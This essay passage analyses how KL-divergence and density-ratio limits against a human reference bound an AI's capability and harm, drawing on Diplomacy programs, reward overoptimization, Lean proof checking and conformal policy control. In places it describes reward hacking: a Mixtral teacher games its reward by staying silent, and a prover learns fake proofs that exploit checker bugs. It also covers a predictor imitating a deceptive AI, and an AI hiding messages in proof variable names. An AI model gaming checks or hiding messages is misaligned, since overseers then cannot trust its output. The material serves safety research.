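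With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Jacob and colleagues also ran games among eight programs. The program with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, a search program with no penalty averaged 31.3%, and the imitation model averaged 7.9%. Each average has a standard error of up to 0.7 points, so the lead over search with no penalty could easily be luck.

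That comparison also understates the role of human play. Even the program with no penalty chose from at most 30 moves per turn, all of which the imitation model rated as likely. Both programs therefore chose among human-like moves, much as best-of-n sampling does, and the penalty only added a preference for the most common ones.

### Why human-like play can help

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why unrestricted training can fail in games like Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can train against itself until it has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. When players must cooperate, many conventions can work and people use only a few of them, so a program that learned to negotiate by talking to copies of itself would almost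 certainly not learn English.

DORA, an earlier program that trained against itself with no human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. It did badly with seven players unless the other six were copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues compared it with two versions of their own program, Diplodocus, which was penalized during training for departing from human play. They also tested BRBot, which learned the best replies to an imitation of human players.

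In the human tournament, each game had one program and six people. The table gives each program's average score and its rank among the 43 players who completed at least five games.

| Program | Score among other programs | Score among people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger penalty in training) | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (weaker penalty in training) | 29% | 26% | 3 |
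| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The Diplodocus scores in games with people have a standard error of 4 points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. DORA's deficit is much harder to dismiss because it was about as large in both kinds of game.

The result is weaker evidence for limits than it seems, because Diplodocus barely limits its own moves. It uses penalties of up to λ = 0.1 to predict what the other players will do, but after the first turn it chooses its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, if people choose two moves equally often and one is better by one percentage point, Diplodocus is about 10^43 times as likely to choose the better one. Diplodocus did well mainly because it planned around how people would respond. A developer could give an AI that ability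 without restricting what the AI itself may do.

Cicero, a later program from the same line of research, played the full game, in which players negotiate by sending messages. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether its messages had contributed to this success.

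Researchers ran 180 games among copies of Cicero and varied what some of the copies could send. Compared with sending random messages, the best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres, the territories that players compete for, and the true effect may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. In about two dozen games with people, Cicero won nearly every time, but the other players could reliably tell it was a machine, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. Its strength came from choosing good moves, and its fluent, human-style messages helped little.

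More recent work has not settled how much human play contributes. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model that beat Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data. Other programs generated that data by searching for good strategies, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to human play.

### A reference that is confidently wrong

All of these references were at least somewhat good at the task. Bostock's *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* examines what happens when the reference is bad at it. It proposes running a powerful, untrusted model beside a weaker one known to be harmless, and mixing their probabilities for each token. The mixture gives the powerful model as much influence as possible without exceeding a set KL divergence from the harmless one.

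Bostock did a related calculation on a toy problem. One small model learned to predict the next item in a sequence, and another learned to choose items that earned a reward between 0 and 5. Bostock then worked out the highest reward that each KL limit would allow. The reward levelled off well below what the second model could earn when the trained predictor was the reference, but came close to the full amount when the reference was an untrained, random model.

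The predictor had learned to be confident about items that earned little reward. Suppose only one of ten possible items earns a reward. A random reference gives that item a probability of 0.1, so choosing it every time takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits of divergence. If a reference is confident in the wrong items and gives the rewarded one a probability of only 0.001, the same choice takes about 10 bits.

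Bostock also found that the trained predictor did better than the random model when the KL limit was small, and could not explain why. The experiment is too simple to show how often real references would be confidently wrong. A random reference would also be useless for writing, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, choosing each token with certainty would take 15.6 bits of KL, or about 31,000 bits for a text of 2,000 tokens. But a language model can be confidently wrong, as the predictor was. If it has learned that experts nearly always reject an idea, it may give a very low probability to text in which the idea turns out to be right.

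### Gains that were not real

A limit does less harm if the outputs it forbids only look good. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to improve a language model. The scores contain errors, and selecting harder for high scores turns up answers that score well because of those errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with language models from the GPT-3 family.

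Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's scores, then used the smaller models to select answers. The true reward rose at first, then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point.

They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward closely followed

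d · (α − β · d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is largest when d = α/(2β), and it returns to zero when d = α/β. Because d is a square root, the whole gain has gone once the KL divergence reaches four times its best value. For training by reward, the formula was

d · (α − β · log d),

which falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the best KL divergence.

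Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reward training also fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

A developer loses nothing by limiting KL divergence to the point where true reward peaks. But that point depends on the method. Training by reward used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a limit that suits one could be much too tight or too loose for the other. Adding a KL penalty didn't increase the true reward at a given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

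The experiment left out some of the ways selection can go wrong. Its true reward came from a model, whose scores can differ from what people want, and the language models were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. With more capable systems, the true reward might peak sooner or fall faster after the peak.

The peak also depends on the quality of the score. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward, so a developer with a better score loses more when a limit keeps the model close to the reference. When a computer can check a proof exactly, there may be no peak at all. More drafts can then only improve the chance of finding a correct proof, and every correct proof that the limit excludes is a loss.

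## Choosing a more capable human reference

The capability ceiling is C · p(S), so a developer can raise it without loosening the limit by comparing the AI with people who succeed more often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on p(H), because people who are better at a task may also be better at doing harm.

### Experts with time to think

Suppose a developer replaces the general public with specialists as the human reference, and the specialists succeed at a task 1,000 times as often and do serious harm ten times as often. The table shows what the AI needs for a 50% chance of success before and after the change.

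| Task | Reference | p(S) | p(H) | C needed | Harm at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Public | 10^−6 | 10^−8 | 500,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Difficult | Specialists | 10^−3 | 10^−7 | 500 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Superhuman | Public | 10^−12 | 10^−8 | 5 × 10^11 | no limit |
| Superhuman | Specialists | 10^−9 | 10^−7 | 5 × 10^8 | no limit |

The harm bound becomes 100 times tighter for both tasks, but for the superhuman task it only falls from 5,000 to 50, which is still above 1 and so rules out nothing. The developer must reduce C to get the benefit. If C stayed at 500,000, the specialists' higher rate of harm would weaken the guarantee for the difficult task from one in 200 to one in 20.

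The tenfold increase in harm is an assumption about specialists that does not follow from the mathematics. If specialists write a fraction a of the public's answers, no text can be more than 1/a times as common among their answers as among the public's. A thousandfold gain in success is possible only if a is at most 1/1,000, and then harm could also rise a thousandfold, which would cancel the gain. Specialists may well do less harm than the public on a question about bridge maintenance, where the public's bad advice comes mostly from ignorance, but they may be the only people able to do serious harm on a question about pathogens.

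Giving people more time can raise p(S) much further, as with the mathematician who rereads a proof. But nobody can collect thousands of answers that each took an expert a year, so the developer needs a model to predict them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers showing a model a record of a researcher starting a project and asking for a record of the outcome one year later. To answer well, the model has to predict what the researcher learned during the year, which probably requires being able to do much of the research.

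An easier method is to describe a better author in the prompt, such as the "good and extremely capable person" in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. The word "good" gives limited protection, because people who do harm while thinking of themselves as good also fit the description.

"Capable" has a similar weakness, since a prompt can only specify what a text looks like. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.) After they added the name of a research organisation to the title, the model claimed to have a full solution, but the passage they print only describes what such a report would contain. The new prompt made the model more likely to claim a solution, but the developer needs it to actually produce one.

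### Authors who may not be human

Accurate prediction alone could lead a model to imitate a deceptive AI posing as a human expert, as Jermyn feared. Hubinger and colleagues ask who would have played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the answer was two exceptional people, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. A good predictor has to infer in the same way who produced any text that people would rarely write.

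Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a million that a text's author is a hostile AI able to produce any requested result, and otherwise expects a human author. If people reach the requested result once in 1,000 attempts, the AI accounts for about 0.1% of the successful texts. If people reach it once in a million attempts, the AI accounts for half. If they reach it once in a billion attempts, the AI accounts for 99.9%, so nearly everything the developer selects for success would be an imitation of the hostile AI.

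Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a developer can't safely ask a model for text that is less likely than the probability the model assigns to a malign superintelligence already existing. They assume that such an AI would always arrange for the requested text to appear. If it would do so only one time in 1,000, the developer could safely ask for text 1,000 times less likely. The model can produce a dangerous imitation without being superintelligent and without examples of hostile AI in its training data, as long as it assigns some probability to such an AI existing.

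There is little direct evidence for this. A version of GPT-3.5 continued an article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer", but the model's later training may have made it more likely to mention AI. Nothing in the example suggests a hostile author. Still, the general inference has become more reasonable since 2023, because AI systems have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove. A well-informed model asked for such a proof should therefore predict an AI author.

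Developers could try to make AI authors less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues find problems with each way of doing so:

- They could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This makes future AI less likely, but can't rule out an AI that already exists.
- They could train the model only on older text, at the cost of everything written since.
- They could remove AI text from the training data, but any that slipped through would teach the model that AI authors are possible. A hostile AI might also persuade people to write what it wanted.
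- They could divide the work into many small requests, each for something people might plausibly produce. If each request has a one in 10,000 chance of imitating a deceptive AI, developers should expect to encounter one after about 10,000 requests. They also can't feed the results into later requests, because a year of research appearing overnight is even less likely than a year of research taking a year.

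Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless consider this kind of conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a predictive model. They think it stops being safe for work that no conceivable human society could do. That limit still allows much work that no individual would produce, such as the proof with ten decisive choices, which people could find by building on each other's results.

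### People who have learned from AI

The human reference can also improve because people themselves improve. In Go, superhuman programs appeared suddenly, and detailed records exist of how professionals played before and after. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of KataGo's own choice.

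The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it created a sequence that no earlier game in their records contained. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on their index of quality than other moves at the same stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves scored about 0.09 points lower.

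Copying can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence by move 21. The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports this explanation. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

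This kind of learning lowers the budget an AI needs. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, professionals' moves have matched those of a superhuman program much more often since 2017. One player in 10,000 would once have made a move such as move 37. If one in 100 would make it now, the budget for playing it every time has fallen from 13.3 bits to 6.6.

The change in style may have been modest, though. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. Beheim measured change from one year to the next, so the slower rate doesn't mean that players went back to their old openings. But he found no new families of openings, so players seem mostly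 to have refined existing strategies.

People haven't caught up with the programs either. Beheim reports that no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A reference based on today's professionals is better than one from 2015 but still falls far short of what an AI can do.

Go is also an unusually favourable case, because a bad move can at worst lose the game. In other fields, people can also learn harmful methods from AI. If an AI invents a new kind of fraud and criminals copy it, p(H) rises along with p(S).

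The Go programs could teach people new moves because they weren't limited to human play. An AI under a density-ratio bound would make such discoveries less often, but it might need to make each one only once. Suppose people succeed at a task once in a million attempts and C is 100. The AI can then succeed at most once in 10,000 attempts, so 50,000 attempts could still produce about five successes. If people can recognise a success and learn from it, p(S) rises for everyone after them. The ceiling would then rise only as fast as people learn, giving them a chance to reject what they didn't like.

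### When human text is partly AI text

Developers usually estimate the human reference from web text, much of which no longer comes from people alone. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for AI detectors' mistakes. It estimates that about 24% of the pages web crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

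Other estimates differ because they count different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. This figure was not similarly corrected for the detector's errors. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third, but Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so this second figure may not represent the whole web. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has been the main author of about half of new English-language articles since early 2025.

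Even a moderate share can change the limit completely. If a fraction a of the reference text comes from an older AI, the mixed reference is

r(y | x) = (1 − a) · p(y | x) + a · m(y | x),

where p describes people and m describes the older AI. Since r is always at least a · m, a new AI with C = 1/a can behave exactly like the older one. At a = 0.24, this takes a budget of only 2.1 bits, however rarely people would write the same things.

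The ceiling can then almost disappear. Suppose the older AI solves one in ten problems of a kind that people practically never solve. The mixed reference solves 2.4% of them, so a new AI could solve every one with C of about 42. But suppose the older AI also does serious harm once in 100,000 attempts, and people do so once in 100 million. Harm is then about 240 times as common in the mixed reference as among people. With C = 1,000, the harm bound weakens from one in 100,000 to about one in 400.

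The 24% figure is an average over pages, but the share that matters is the one for the situation at hand. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% for pages on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% for pages on the least linked. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on only about 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies (.edu and .gov sites). For a question that people seldom write about but chatbots answer every day, most of the available text could come from AI.

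Including AI text in the reference can also reduce how much of the budget goes on style. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes (the long dashes common in AI text) were about twice as frequent on the web as in 2023, and that commas before the last item in a list had risen by 63%. In the earlier example, matching a house style found in one of every 32 human texts used 5 bits. If 24% of the reference is AI text in that style, matching it uses only 1.9 bits, leaving about 3 more for content.

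Unusual ideas could become rarer in the reference at the same time. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quotes a study of new websites, which found evidence that AI text reduces the variety of meanings on the web. If so, adding AI text to the reference would make common answers more common and might lower p(S) for work that depends on an uncommon idea.

A developer could avoid all this by using only text from before 2022, when almost none of the web was AI-written, according to an estimate by Visokay and colleagues. But the reference would then omit later events and whatever people have since learned from AI.

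### An imitator is not the person it imitates

A reference trained entirely on human text can still predict people's behavior incorrectly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a person who always gives a safe answer and a model of that person that gives a harmful answer 0.5% of the time. An AI that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes gives the harmful answer, which the person never does.

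Ordinary training would barely penalize the mistake. It rewards the model for giving high probability to what people actually write, and the model already gives the person's only answer a probability of 99.5%. The error adds about 0.007 bits per answer to the training loss. With C = 200, an AI could exploit that error to give the harmful answer every time.

Errors of this kind are hardest to avoid in new situations. By the earlier theorem about unprecedented events, an AI can start seeking reward after such an event with a small increase in KL divergence. That increase occurs only once and accounts for everything the AI does afterwards.

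Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an AI to play a teacher in written conversations, while the original Mixtral model played the student. The teacher received a higher reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model over a 256-token conversation to 10 nats (14.4 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (28.9 bits) in others.

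The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. When both the teacher and the student said nothing, they could fit many empty replies into the 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more empty replies.

Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a conversation contained several silences, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the teacher didn't behave more like a person. It was silent about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20.

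GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and usually preferred the less heavily trained teacher.

| Comparison | Times the first was better | Times the second was better |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Original model and 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 10-nat teacher and 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 17.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the AI always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think, though they did not measure it, that real teachers would even more rarely repeatedly ignore a student who said things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the AI stayed within 10 nats of the reference model but moved more than 10 nats away from people. The experiment also tests only part of the theory, because silence was easy for the model to continue and happened to earn a high reward, whereas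 the theorem is about behaviour that is simple because it seeks reward.

Whatever the developer intends, the limit the system enforces therefore depends on the model's probabilities, p̂, rather than the real human probabilities, p. The AI can succeed with probability up to C · p̂(S) and do harm with probability up to C · p̂(H). Suppose people would succeed at a task once in 10^12 attempts, but the model gives success a probability of one in 1,000 because the situation is new to it. An AI with C = 1,000 could then succeed every time, whereas the real human probabilities would limit it to one success in 10^9 attempts.

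The developer may have chosen C = 1,000 because people do serious harm only once in 100 million attempts, which would limit the AI's rate to one in 100,000. If the base model also overestimates the rate of harm in the new situation, at one in 10,000, the real limit is one in ten. It may not make this second error, since a base model with knowledge of two fields may combine them far more often than people do without being any more harmful. But if an AI regularly exceeds the human ceiling under a small C, the base model is wrong about people in that situation, so evidence about how rarely people do harm no longer supports the guarantee.

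The developer could instead measure harm in the model's own text. If three million samples contained no serious harm, the developer could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. This works only for situations the developer can reproduce in advance, and only if someone can recognise the harm.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the people. For example, three models of a city's engineers might disagree about the bridge.

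| Model | Seal the joints | Buy cheaper paint | Stop inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cautious reference | 40% | 30% | 0% |

The cautious reference never stops inspections, because model A assigns zero probability to the engineers stopping them. The reference's probabilities add up to only 70%, and it asks a person for help the other 30% of the time. An AI limited by this reference can also ask for help when it has no permissible action.

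If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious reference never gives an action more probability than people would. An AI within some KL budget of the reference is therefore also within that budget of the people, and the same is true of a density-ratio bound. If the correct model was on the list at the start, developers can make it as likely as they like that it stays there by keeping less plausible models too. But the models on a longer list disagree more, so the AI has to ask for help more often.

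These requests become rarer as the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubed probabilities of a request at each step have a finite sum, even over unlimited time. The probability can therefore exceed any fixed level, such as 10%, only a finite number of times. New situations will still cause requests, and people may most want the AI's help in those situations.

The same caution applies to useful ideas. If even one plausible model gives zero probability to people writing a particular proof, the AI can't write it either. Cohen and colleagues accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could hold back a superhuman system, and they claim only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Training several language models and taking the lowest probability would be a start towards the cautious reference, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely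 on this where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

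## Loosening the limit for selected tasks

A better reference raises the capability ceiling, but in the earlier example even using specialists as the reference gave no useful guarantee against harm on the superhuman task. A developer could also keep C small for most requests and raise it only where people want superhuman output, such as C = 10 for ordinary questions and C = 5 × 10^11, the value that the superhuman task needed, for open conjectures.

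If p(H) is 10^−8, as before, the harm bound for those conjectures is vacuous, so the developer needs another way to check the output before anyone uses it.

### How good the check has to be

Suppose the system releases an output only if it passes a check, and let H′ be the set of harmful outputs that would pass. The proof of the harm bound applies to any set of texts, so the system releases a harmful output with probability at most C · p(H′). If the system can submit up to T outputs, stopping when one passes, this limit is T times as high.

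A check that misses 1% of the harmful texts people write reduces the relevant probability from 10^−8 to 10^−10, so the developer can multiply C by 100, an extra 6.6 bits, and keep the same guarantee. The superhuman task needs a much larger increase, to C = 5 × 10^11. To keep harm below one in 1,000 at that value, p(H′) has to be at most 2 × 10^−15, so the check can miss at most one in five million of the harmful texts that people would write.

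Such a low miss rate would be hard to establish by testing, because the check would have to catch all of about 15 million harmful examples before the developer could be 95% confident of that rate. For superhuman output, an argument that the check can't fail would be much better, and mathematics comes close to providing one.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof in Lean is code, and a program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the kernel is the only part of the process that provides mathematical certainty. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, even if people would write that proof only once in 10^30 attempts.

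The software around the kernel is less reliable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that AI models can find bugs in it and produce proofs that seem to pass without a proper check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained with Lean's verdict as the main source of reward learned nine tricks for writing fake proofs that compiled. Its developers responded by comparing the structure of the submitted code with that of the original problem. An AI with a large C could use a remaining bug every time, even if people would almost never find it.

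The kernel also can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the closed interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. A correct Lean version states that there is a point x in the set where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point y. One faulty version reverses the order, stating that for every point y there is some x with a value at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Another omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. The paper reports that current translation systems accept all three.

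*FaithformBench* (2026) sorts such mistakes by their effect. A translation can make a true statement false, make a false statement true, or change the meaning in some other way. Lean can help expose the first two kinds, since a proof of the formal statement or its negation settles whether the translation is true. But someone also has to know whether the original statement was true, which is impossible while it is still an open conjecture.

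Translation is less reliable when the original contains an error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The translation wouldn't compile with the slip, so the system kept revising it until it had silently corrected the mistake.

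*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library of statistical theory, calls a proof of the wrong statement the most dangerous failure its creators met. An AI agent repeatedly checked three false statements without detecting that they were false. It kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and treat repeated failure as a reason to recheck the statement. But repeated failure occurs only when the mistaken statement is false or very hard to prove, so it would not expose the trivial version of the maximum theorem, which would pass at once.

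People can do this review for many problems because a conjecture is usually much shorter than its proof. If they write or approve the statement of the conjecture, only the proof contains unrestricted AI output.

### Publishing the proof or only the verdict

A correct proof can still affect its readers in ways that Lean doesn't check. The AI could use the comments to persuade them of something, or hide a message in the proof's details. If a proof contains 100 names and the AI can choose each from 16 suitable words, the names alone can carry 400 bits, enough for 50 characters of text. A program could delete the comments and replace the names with numbers, but the AI could still hide some information in its choice of steps. The mathematics itself could also be dangerous, for example if the proof contains a fast method of breaking widely used encryption.

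The developer could avoid most of this by keeping the proof secret and reporting only the word "proved". People would almost never write that word truthfully about a famous open conjecture, so its density ratio may far exceed any small bound. But the harm would come from the word being false, and the kernel prevents that if the surrounding software works. The AI can then choose only whether to submit a valid proof, so it has at most one bit of influence over each answer.

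If a proof is kept secret, nobody can learn a new technique from the verdict alone. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues that a formal proof is useful beyond a yes-or-no verdict only if it follows the reasoning of the original argument, so that people can study and teach from it.

Even a one-word answer can be very useful. If Melanie Matchett Wood is right about Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the word "disproved" might have been enough to lead the right experts to a counterexample. A one-word answer would have helped much less with problem 548, where the hard part was finding the argument.

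A compromise is to let a second AI, with a small C, read the checked proof and explain it. The limit would keep its explanation close to what people would write after reading the same proof, so if something in the proof misled people, the explanation could repeat it.

### Designs tested before use

No tool checks a drug or a bridge the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Developers can test a design before anyone relies on it, but they learn only about the properties they measure.

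*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated version of protein design that shows how narrow a test can be. Each design is a sequence of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. The test rejects any sequence containing a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols, because such a sequence represents a protein that a laboratory couldn't produce. It scores the others by how closely they match four target patterns of four symbols each. Neither measure covers toxicity, so a real protein could do perfectly on both and still be poisonous.

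Gaps in the tests' coverage severely limit how far the developer can raise C. Suppose half of the harmful designs that people would propose are poisonous, and the other half would collapse or fail to work. A perfect test for collapse and failure leaves all the poisonous designs in H′, so p(H′) is half of p(H), and the developer can only double C. Adding a toxicity test that catches 99% of the poisonous designs would let the developer raise C to 200 times its original value. This increase is useful for difficult tasks but far smaller than the superhuman task requires.

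Testing also comes too late to prevent some harms. A laboratory has to make a virus before it can test it, and anyone else who reads the design can make it too.

### Choosing the limit from a safe record

The methods so far leave the choice of C to the developer. Prinster and colleagues propose *conformal policy control*, which sets this limit from a record of past behaviour, so the developer chooses only the tolerated rate of failure, α. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The method starts with a safe policy, whose rate of failure is already acceptable, and a new policy trained to perform better.

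1. The safe policy answers a set of requests, and someone records which answers fail.
2. The developer can use part of the record to train the new policy, and keeps the rest for calibration.
3. For a trial limit β, the system caps the new policy's probability for each answer at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.
4. It estimates how often the capped policy would fail, giving each recorded answer a weight equal to the capped policy's probability for it divided by the safe policy's.
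5. It adds one imaginary answer to the record, which fails as badly as possible and has the largest weight the system expects to meet.
6. It starts with a very small β and raises it until the estimate exceeds α, then uses the last value that passed.

In symbols, if p is the safe policy and t is the new one, the capped policy is

q(y | x) = min(t(y | x), β · p(y | x)) / ψ,

where ψ is the sum of the capped probabilities before rescaling. The rescaling means that β is not the same as C. No answer can be more than β/ψ times as likely as under the safe policy, so C = β/ψ.

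Suppose a safe policy has given 900 routine answers and 100 ambitious ones. None of the routine answers failed, but ten of the ambitious ones did. The new policy gives ambitious answers 90% of the time, and the developer tolerates a 5% failure rate.

| Policy | Routine answers | Ambitious answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| New | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Capped, with β = 0.84 | 54% | 46% | 4.6% |

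At β = 0.84, the capped policy gives ambitious answers about 4.57 times as often as the safe policy does. The ten recorded failures and the imaginary one each have that weight, so the estimated failure rate is

11 × 4.57 / (1,000 + 4.57) = 5.0%.

A higher β would exceed the tolerance. Without the imaginary answer, the method would have allowed ambitious answers 50% of the time.

The imaginary answer and the slow search guard against underestimating risk. A developer who estimates the risk of many policies from the record and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

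The system then applies the limit by *rejection sampling*. The new policy writes a draft y, and the system keeps it with probability min(1, β · p(y | x) / t(y | x)). In the example, the system keeps every routine draft and about 9% of the ambitious ones, so it needs 5.4 drafts per answer on average. When β is small, drawing drafts from the safe policy and using a different acceptance rule can take less computation.

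Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in proportion, when one recorded answer replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee is 5.95%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the working system approximates them.

The guarantee also holds only on average across requests, so the failure rate could be much higher for one kind of question if it is lower for others. The developer may have to recalibrate when people start asking different questions.

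### What the experiments controlled

Prinster and colleagues tested a related method on GPT-3.5's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. It uses the same cautious search, but to set a confidence threshold for each claim in an answer instead of a limit on a ratio. The method removed claims below the threshold to keep the share of false claims among the rest below a target. It met every target from 0.5% to 10%, and it kept at least as many true claims as two established methods, often many more. GPT-3.5 also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the method controlled the share of claims that GPT-3.5 judged false, which may differ from the share that were medically wrong.

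The experiments on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to learn from, did limit the ratio. The program started with 48 examples and chose ten more, one at a time, favouring those it was least certain about. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual examples as likely to break a constraint and set the tolerated rate of violations at 20%. They used data on robot arms (8,192 records), aircraft wing noise (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). In all three cases, the method kept violations at the target rate while the program's predictions improved.

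In some cases, the limited program made better predictions than the unlimited one. The experiment's design probably explains part of this. Examples that broke the constraint had much noisier measurements, so a program that avoided them got cleaner data.

The test on simulated protein design used a small language model with 14 million parameters. The safe policy learned from about 100,000 sequences from an older search method, and 20 rounds of further training then improved it. Without a limit, more than 80% of the model's sequences were soon infeasible, meaning they contained a forbidden pair. With a limit, the model stayed near the chosen failure rate and still found better designs over time. Moderate limits did slightly better than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer tests on sequences that couldn't work.

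"Moderate" here means a tolerated failure rate above 60%, which is reasonable when a failure only wastes a test. In another simulated task, where the tolerated rate was 40%, the method again kept failures below that rate and matched or improved on the usual approach.

These results support choosing C from data when failures are common and minor. The lowest tolerance tested was 0.5%, 500,000 times the rate of harm in the running example.

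### Harms too rare for the record

If people do serious harm once in 100 million attempts, a record of one million answers has a 99% chance of containing no serious harm. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 90%. The record would probably show no serious harm in either case, so the developer couldn't use it to tell which rate is true.

Conformal policy control handles this honestly, because the imaginary answer always counts as a failure. Suppose the record contains n answers and no harm. If the capped policy can give an answer up to C times as often as the safe policy does, the estimated rate of harm is about

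C / (n + C).

With a million harmless answers and C = 1,000, the method can certify a rate of about one in 1,000. Certifying a rate of one in a million at the same C would take about a billion harmless answers. A developer who somehow knew that p(H) was 10^−8 could guarantee a rate of one in 100,000 at C = 1,000 without any record of harmless answers.

The other term in the guarantee causes the same difficulty. If ε is 0.01, the total is about 1% however small α is. Certifying a rate of one in a million would therefore also require that changing any single answer have almost no effect on the choice of β.

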